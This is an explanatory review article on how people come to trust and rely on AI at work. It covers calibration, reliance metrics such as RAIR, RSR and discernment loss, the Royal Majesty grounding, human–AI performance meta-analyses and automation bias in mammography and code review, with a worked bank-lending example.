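# Trust in AI at work: how overtrust and distrust affect results and adoption, and what design and governance can do

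## What trust in an AI system is, and how it can go wrong

Research on trust in AI examines how people come to depend on AI systems and whether they do so to the right degree. This matters at work because many systems there produce a recommendation, a score or a draft, and an employee decides what to do with it. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls.

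*AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for matching human control to risk, gives a simple example from bank lending. A model uses an applicant's income, credit history and loan purpose to predict the chance of default, then recommends approving or refusing the loan. A loan officer reviews the recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. An override is a user's decision not to follow the system's output in a given case.

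Suppose the system recommends refusing a loan to someone who changed jobs two months ago. The recommendation is correct only if the applicant would have defaulted, and the officer does not know whether they would have.

| | Officer accepts the refusal | Officer overrides it and lends |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant would have defaulted (output correct) | The bank avoids a loss | The bank makes a bad loan |
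| Applicant would have repaid (output wrong) | The bank loses a good customer, who goes without credit | The officer corrects the system's mistake |

Overreliance means accepting outputs that one should have rejected (bottom left). Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring outputs that one should have accepted (top right). The other two outcomes are appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is the better guide and one's own judgement when that is better. Some errors are harder for the officer to see than others. A bad loan shows up in the accounts, but nothing shows that a refused applicant would have repaid. So when the system recommends refusal, the officer discovers a mistake only after overriding the system and making a bad loan.

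Language models complicate this picture because their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. For example, an officer might accept an application summary that has the right income but a made-up employer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also count it as overreliance when someone gives a system a task that nobody should delegate to it.

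### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The four outcomes don't depend on how the officer feels about the system. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on a system's output, while trust is an attitude. Later researchers most often cite the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as the attitude that an agent (another person or an automated system) will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An officer would not need trust if they knew which applicants would repay, or if they had nothing to lose from a bad loan.

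Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs the task in question. It is a property of the system, whereas trust is a state of the user. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, makes this distinction central and treats appropriate reliance as the goal, rather than more trust for its own sake.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude within a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether a person intends to rely on the system, and time pressure affects whether they act on that intention. Someone may therefore trust a tool but not use it because opening it takes longer than the decision is worth.

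An older definition, by the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), puts trust one step later in the sequence, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) reconciles the two definitions. In its model, a person weighs the attitude against what they expect to gain or lose without the system, and the willingness follows from that comparison. A person can therefore view the system accurately and still make the wrong decision. For example, an officer may judge the model's weaknesses correctly but follow it anyway because they underrate their own skill.

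People can also rely on an AI system they do not trust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The judge may distrust it after a bad experience but still base sentences on it, for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility. Employees are often in the same position. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) notes that people can use AI without trusting it because it is convenient, their employer requires it or switching is difficult. A bank that makes its lending model compulsory therefore cannot tell from login figures whether staff trust it. High trust may be equally poor evidence of a system's quality. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes trust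 a system because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its reliability and its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether people are using it for that. A loan officer could ask how past recommendations turned out, whether the model weighs factors relevant to repayment, and whether its designers meant it for this kind of loan. A model built for consumer credit may assess small-business loans poorly even if it has a good record and a sensible method.

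These grounds correspond loosely to ability, integrity and benevolence, qualities that people look for in one another. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that ability carries over to machines reasonably well, but that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". Lee and See accept much of this. They write that automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. If that is right, a question about the purpose of a lending model is a question about the supplier who built it and the managers who decided what to do with it.

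People can start to trust a system before they have seen how it performs. A newly installed system has no record at the bank, so in the first weeks an officer must rely mostly on the supplier's description and management's announcements, and learns how the system performs only later. Lee and See argue that trust is sturdier when it has several grounds than when it has only one.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches actual accuracy. Lee and See apply the idea to trust, which is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Overtrust tends to lead to overreliance and distrust to underreliance, but the judge's case shows that this does not always happen.

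A person's trust in an AI system can match its overall accuracy and still be too high for some cases. For example, a hypothetical lending model might get 76 of 80 applications from salaried employees right, but only 13 of 20 from self-employed people. A loan officer who expects it to be right 89% of the time is correct overall, but trusts it far too much with self-employed applicants, for whom it is right only 65% of the time. The officer's trust lacks specificity, Lee and See's term for how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. They use "resolution" for how much trust changes when capability does. Someone with poor resolution trusts a model that is right 65% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

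Too much or too little trust can reinforce itself. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they learn little that might change their minds. When they trust a system highly, they may watch it less closely, miss its occasional faults, and come to trust it even more.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have overextended calibration to decisions where nobody can. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker had good grounds to trust the recommendation. The problem was treating the decision as a choice of the shortest path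 when waiting or turning back was also possible.

Banks also face decisions that no one could score as right or wrong, such as whether to lend in a declining town at all. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and the choice to follow or override a credit recommendation is mostly one of those, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. Their objection is stronger when staff ask an AI system what the bank should be trying to do.

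### Misuse, disuse and the *Royal Majesty*

In 1997, several years before Lee and See, Parasuraman and Riley classified how people behave towards automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off, misuse means that they rely on it too much, and disuse means that they neglect or underuse it. Misuse here involves no malice, unlike in current debates about AI and crime. Later research has named some of the habits behind these errors. They include automation bias, a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag, and algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better.

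Parasuraman and Riley's remaining term, abuse, describes designers or managers automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may start with an earlier decision by a designer or manager.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* involved both kinds of failure. The ship had an autopilot that steered by a satellite positioning (GPS) receiver, neither of which was AI in the present sense. On 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people aboard, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

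The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and current. The only signs were a one-second series of chirps and the letters SOL and DR on a display three inches high. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to detect the change. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west, and by the NTSB's count the crew failed to notice for more than 34 hours.

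The officers checked their position, but mostly in ways that could not have exposed the fault. Every hour an officer plotted it by hand, using coordinates from the same GPS receiver. An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate had differed by more than 200 metres, but both now came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed. The ship also had an independent radio positioning system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, but the officers did not systematically compare its readings with the GPS position.

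As the ship neared land, there were also signs outside the bridge that it was off course. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes without seeing the buoy itself. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water dead ahead. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display".

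The officers had reason to trust the GPS, which had been reliable for three and a half years. Their confidence may have been roughly right for its whole period of service, but it did not change when the receiver did. Lee and See describe this as a lack of specificity.

Others shared the fault with the officers. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, lists overreliance, poor training and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system among the probable causes. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator courses, but the owner had bought none. Parasuraman and Riley call this sort of neglect "abuse".

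### Whose trust, and what depends on it

The owner, officers and passengers of the *Royal Majesty* all depended on the same navigation system but knew very different things about it. Much the same is true of the people affected by a bank's lending model. Executives decide to buy the model largely on the supplier's figures and average results, and they worry about credit losses, regulatory penalties and the bank's reputation. Loan officers see individual cases, including the ones the model gets wrong, and hear about the model from colleagues. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust before a person has direct experience. Applicants usually see a single decision. They cannot inspect the model's record, and nobody asked them whether the bank should rely on it.

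People affected by the same AI system can differ in their goals as well as their information. Lee and See define trust in relation to the goals of the person who trusts, so a system can deserve one party's trust but not another's. A model that recommends refusing every doubtful loan applicant may suit a bank that wants few defaults, but it does not suit the applicants who would have repaid. An executive's confidence in a system is therefore weak evidence that staff or customers share that confidence, or should.

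For an organisation, the main practical effects of trust are on reliability and uptake. Reliability here means how often the final decision is right, after the employee has accepted or overridden the AI system's output. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the usual aim as complementary performance, where the human and the AI together do better than either would alone. Human review does not guarantee this. Suppose a lending model is right on 90 applications out of 100. An officer who accepts every recommendation also gets 90 right. An officer who catches five of the ten errors but overrides eight correct recommendations gets 87. The second officer works harder but lacks discernment, the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

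Uptake is whether, how often and for which tasks people in an organisation use a system. An accurate model that loan officers avoid does not improve the bank's decisions. High uptake means little by itself, because a bank can order its officers to use the model, and officers who accept every recommendation without checking it still count as users. Raising uptake can also conflict with keeping trust at the level the model merits. A manager who persuades staff to trust the model more will probably increase its use, but if they come to trust it too much, they will also accept more of its errors.

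## How reliance is measured and what errors of trust cost

When a loan officer accepts a correct AI recommendation, the bank's records do not show whether the officer judged the advice well or had already reached the same answer. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the officer would have decided without the AI. Most ask for the decision twice, before and after showing the AI's recommendation.

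### Deciding twice

In a two-step experiment, a participant makes a decision about a case, then sees the AI system's advice and either keeps the first decision or changes it. The method comes from older research on how people use advice from other people.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it with 200 people recruited online. For each of 16 hotel reviews, participants judged whether the review was genuine or fake, saw the AI's prediction, and then judged again. Each correct decision earned 12 cents on top of a fixed payment.

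A person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Some researchers look only at the advice and the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the first decision, so they count different cases.

| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Label without the first decision | Schemmer and colleagues' label |
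|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
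| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

In a yes-or-no task, the four uncounted combinations are those where the person and the AI initially gave the same answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on, and if they change it, they are following neither the AI nor their own first view. Leaving these cases out also separates two ethically different kinds of error, those where wrong advice led someone to give up a right answer and those where the person would have been wrong anyway.

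Researchers have not settled on one scheme for measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that ten ignored the person's first decision and ten followed Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme that names all eight combinations and sorts them by whether the outcome was good or bad. A rate of "overreliance" in one paper may therefore include cases that another paper leaves out.

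### Four measures

Researchers summarise the results of these experiments with several fractions. Four are common.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Cases where the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the first decision and the advice differed |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases where the person was wrong at first and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct |
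| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases where the person was right at first and resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong |

The agreement and switch fractions measure how much people rely on the AI, whether or not they should. RAIR and RSR measure how well people choose when to rely on it. Both are needed because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 but an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A score of 1 on both would mean following the AI in every disagreement where it was right and in none where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues treat this as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could notice.

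*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) shows that the agreement fraction reveals little by itself about whether people rely on an AI appropriately. The researchers gave 249 people logic questions with four possible answers, and set the AI to be right on four of every six. Participants' final answers matched the AI's 66.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the AI was right. But they got only 56.9% of the questions right, about ten percentage points fewer than if they had accepted every AI answer. Their rate of agreement was about appropriate overall, but they agreed too often on questions the AI got wrong.

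RAIR and RSR also need to be interpreted with care. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that these people relied on the AI far too little. However, the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI, which was 86% accurate in general, was right on exactly half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants were right 55.5% of the time before seeing the advice. In a yes-or-no task, whichever of the two is right more often overall is also right more often when they disagree. A participant who could not tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore all of it, which would have given a RAIR of 0, so the low figure may partly reflect sensible caution.

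Individual scores can also rest on very few cases. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju asked questions in sets of six and gave wrong advice on two questions in each set. RSR counts only the questions that a participant answered correctly before receiving wrong advice, so a person's score for a set could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A workplace with an accurate system would have a similar problem. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, an employee sees ten wrong outputs in 1,000 cases, too few to say much about that employee.

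RAIR and RSR remain in use, for example in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which applies them to reliance on a biased AI system. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often people correct wrong advice. Participants did so in 40.0% of cases when the advice came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank takes 1,000 past loans and has a loan officer and an AI system separately judge whether each borrower repaid. The officer is right in 800 cases and the AI in 900. Both are right in 720 cases and both are wrong in 20. They disagree in the other 260, of which the AI is right in 180 and the officer in 80.

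The officer can sort these disagreements into two types. In 160 of them the borrower has a salaried job (type A), and the AI is right in 140. In the other 100 the borrower is self-employed (type B), and the AI is right in only 40. The officer does best by following the AI in type A and keeping their own answer in type B, which gives 140 + 60 right answers among the disagreements. Adding the 720 cases where both were right brings the total to 920, more than either would get alone.

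Now suppose the officer has only a vague sense of this pattern and follows the AI in 120 cases of type A and 40 of type B, chosen at random within each type.

| Officer's choice | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI, type A | 120 | 105 |
| Keeps own answer, type A | 40 | 5 |
| Follows the AI, type B | 40 | 16 |
| Keeps own answer, type B | 60 | 36 |
| All disagreements | 260 | 162 |

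With the AI's help, the officer gets 720 + 162 = 882 answers right, up from 800 alone, but accepting every output would have given the bank 900. RAIR is 121/180, or 67%, because the officer switched to the AI's answer in 105 + 16 of the 180 cases where only the AI was right. RSR is 41/80, or 51%.

A manager who saw only the agreement and switch fractions could not tell an officer who gets 920 right from one who gets 882. Under the best policy the officer also follows the AI in 160 of the 260 disagreements, so the switch fraction is 62% and the agreement fraction is 90% in both cases.

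Even the best policy scores below 1, with a RAIR of 140/180 (78%) and an RSR of 60/80 (75%). An officer who follows it accepts 20 wrong outputs in type A and rejects 40 correct ones in type B, because they cannot see anything that distinguishes those cases from the rest. A score below 1 therefore does not prove that anyone decided badly.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate unavoidable errors from avoidable ones. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the AI's advice and the person's first answer, and who knows how often each source is right in similar cases. The ideal decision-maker must still choose between the person's answer and the AI's.

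Guo and colleagues work with average payoffs, but the number of right answers serves the same purpose here.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | Share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer | 160/260 |
| Rational baseline (R₀) | Best result from always following the same source | 900 |
| Rational benchmark (R) | Best result from choosing case by case | 920 |
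| Possible gain (R − R₀) | The most that combining the two sources can add | 20 |
| Benchmark at the person's reliance level (Rₘ) | Best result from following the AI exactly as often as the person does | 920 |
| Actual performance (B) | What the person achieves | 882 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀) | 0 |
| Discernment loss | (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀) | 38/20 = 1.9 |

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discernment loss, which Guo and colleagues call "discrimination loss", is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. The officer in the example has no reliance loss but a discernment loss of 1.9, which means that following the AI in the wrong cases lost nearly twice as much performance as the partnership could have gained.

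Suppose a more cautious officer has the opposite problem, following the AI in 80 cases of type A and never in type B. This officer gets 70 + 10 + 60 of the disagreements right, and 860 cases right in total. Nobody who followed the AI in only 80 disagreements could do better, so discernment loss is 0 and reliance loss is 60/20, or 3. Evidence that the AI is usually right in type A might persuade this officer to use it more. The officer who gets 882 already follows the AI often enough and needs to know where it fails, so general encouragement to trust it would not help.

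Guo and colleagues say that a person over-relies only when their reliance level is above the ideal one. By that standard, the officer with 882 right answers relies on the AI to the right degree, even though they abandon a right answer for wrong advice 39 times and reject correct advice 59 times. They prefer this definition because judging each case by its outcome can lead to contradictions. For example, a person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to have relied on it too little, yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, a sign of relying too much.

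The best decision depends partly on what each mistake would cost, and mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank ten times as much as turning away a good customer, and count the cost of turning one away as 1. In a type A disagreement, the AI recommends lending, the officer wants to refuse, and the AI has a 140/160 (87.5%) chance of being right. Lending has an expected cost of 0.125 × 10 = 1.25, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.875 × 1 = 0.875. The officer should refuse, although the AI is probably right. A bank that scored its officers on accuracy would record most of these refusals as errors.

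When Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, they reached conclusions that the original researchers had not. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not help, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

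In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' judgments. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, while others made their own prediction first. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discernment loss. Asking for a first decision, as the two-step method does, therefore seems to change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Results from two-step experiments may not carry over to the many workplace tools that show the recommendation alongside the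 case.

The framework is also harder to apply outside the loan example, where the two types of case were known in advance. Reviews and case files all differ, so an analyst must estimate how often the AI is right in similar cases. Treating every case as unique sets the benchmark too high, because the ideal decision-maker then in effect knows the answers, while grouping similar cases can set it too low. Guo and colleagues used the high estimate for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with the low one. Their method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it does not cover someone who sets a credit limit between the two.

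### How people and AI perform together

The officer with 882 right answers did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Experiments show the same pattern on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

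Vaccaro and colleagues compared different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which the researchers call "augmentation", but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They therefore found no average "synergy", their term for an improvement on both.

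The average hides large differences, and who was better alone mattered most.

| Experiments | Combination against the better of person or AI alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are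 also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Their data cannot confirm this, but the hypothesis fits the idea that people often lack discernment.

The difference between decision tasks and creative tasks is less certain. Only 34 of the 370 results involved creating content, and the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person who writes or designs with an AI can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the system. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between their answers.

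The average loss may not apply in every setting. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the types of task and system explained only some of that variation. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat better results, though the evidence is tentative.

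### Evidence from generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. The same researchers have since built an automated successor, which AI agents run and update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 edition (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments, so more capable systems had not removed the average loss.

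That comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether the AI helped people but not whether people added anything to the AI. A company that runs a trial without an AI-only condition may likewise see staff improve without learning that their changes made the AI's output worse. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may still rule out full automation.

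*AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 paper had only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer finding is only a correlation, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated method, and a second AI agent disagreed with 17% of the decisions on which papers to include, in cases where it could not get the full text. Smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits over people alone, so the figure of 0.53 may be too high. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are older than those now in use.

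Other recent results look more favourable, partly because researchers use the word "synergy" differently. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports synergy, but by this it means that people did better with AI than alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues would call augmentation. In a second dataset, where people only received advice from an AI, they gained nothing on questions the AI got wrong. The paper also found that skill at working with AI is only moderately related to skill at solving problems alone, so an organisation cannot assume that its best unaided employees will also be its best users of AI.

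In some cases, people and AI also clearly do better together than either does alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out. Pooling answers this way does not depend on one person's ability to decide which advice to accept.

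### Who took part in the experiments

Much of the evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people who do not do the job being studied. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers who complete short online tasks for small payments. About half of the papers listed this as a limitation. A loan officer with ten years' experience knows more than a crowd worker about which cases are unusual and has more to lose from a bad decision. Experiments with novices cannot show whether that experience improves discernment or makes the officer too quick to dismiss the AI.

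In seven of the 22 experiments, researchers simulated the AI and decided in advance what advice participants would see. This let them control how often the advice was wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real system. Most experiments observed participants for a single session, so they provide little evidence of how reliance changes over months of use. More experiments measured overreliance (13) than underreliance (eight), which makes the harm from ignoring good advice harder to estimate.

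Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer, which RAIR and RSR require. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to develop measures for generative AI, whose output people can accept in part, edit or use as a starting point. If an employee keeps most of an AI-written report and rewrites one section, none of the eight combinations describes what happened. A researcher could score each factual statement separately, but would need another way to judge whether the employee was right to accept the report's structure, emphasis and advice.

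## Why people accept wrong outputs

A loan officer who refuses a good customer because the lending model recommended it makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. An officer who never examines a forged payslip because the model failed to flag it makes an error of omission, which means missing a problem the system did not point out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, attributes both to automation bias. Employees can avoid errors of commission by examining the outputs they receive, but to avoid errors of omission they must also look at material the system did not flag.

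Complacency is a related problem. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes it as people's general expectation that automation will work, even though they don't know whether it will.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings in medical scans

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, takes the clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

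| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The radiologists in the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

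The researchers made up the suggestions rather than using a real AI system, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The readings also had no consequences for patients. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than with no suggestion, so some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers may reflect help from the right suggestions.

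In a more recent study of errors of omission with a commercially available system, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten breast-screening readers assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, according to AuntMinnie's trade news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*). On the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these images.

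The same readers coped better with the AI's false alarms than with cancers it left unmarked. In 14 cancer-free cases where the AI marked something suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, so the order of the readings may have affected the results.

A reader can fairly easily check a mark on a scan by looking at the spot, and skilled readers seem to do this well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases.

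Directing a radiologist's attention is also how these systems help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a 2025 experiment in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They looked more at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast, which works well as long as the AI flags the right areas.

### Why people stop checking

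A run of correct outputs gives people a reason to check less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a fault that made automatic checks fail, and in others a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

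Participants fixed the silent fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. They fixed it in 12 of the 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of the 11 where a single correct task came in between. This suggests a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and participants did no better overall on silent faults after a visible failure than before one.

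A larger experiment found no effect from a short run of good results. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People treated the later figures the same way whether the first three were all correct or all wrong. Three outputs may be too few to form a habit, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had seen their GPS work for three and a half years.

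Checking also takes effort. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

An employee who cannot check everything may look for signs that someone else already has. Polished writing used to be a reasonable sign, since a person who cited a page number had usually consulted the source, but a language model can produce an equally neat reference to a page that does not exist. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people can feel sure of work they have not checked properly. When participants missed a silent fault, they rated their confidence in the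 finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

People also check less when responsibility seems shared. *The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) describes six experiments by Khanh Bao Quang Le and Werner Kunz with more than 1,300 participants. People were more likely to accept the AI's errors when it was unclear who had to check its outputs. Members of teams whose work depended on one another tended to assume someone else would catch the errors.

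Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if the reviewers rely on each other. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, so 20% get through. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would let through only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches just 50%, 25% get through.

People accept some wrong outputs for reasons that have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

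### Why a more accurate system's errors can be harder to catch

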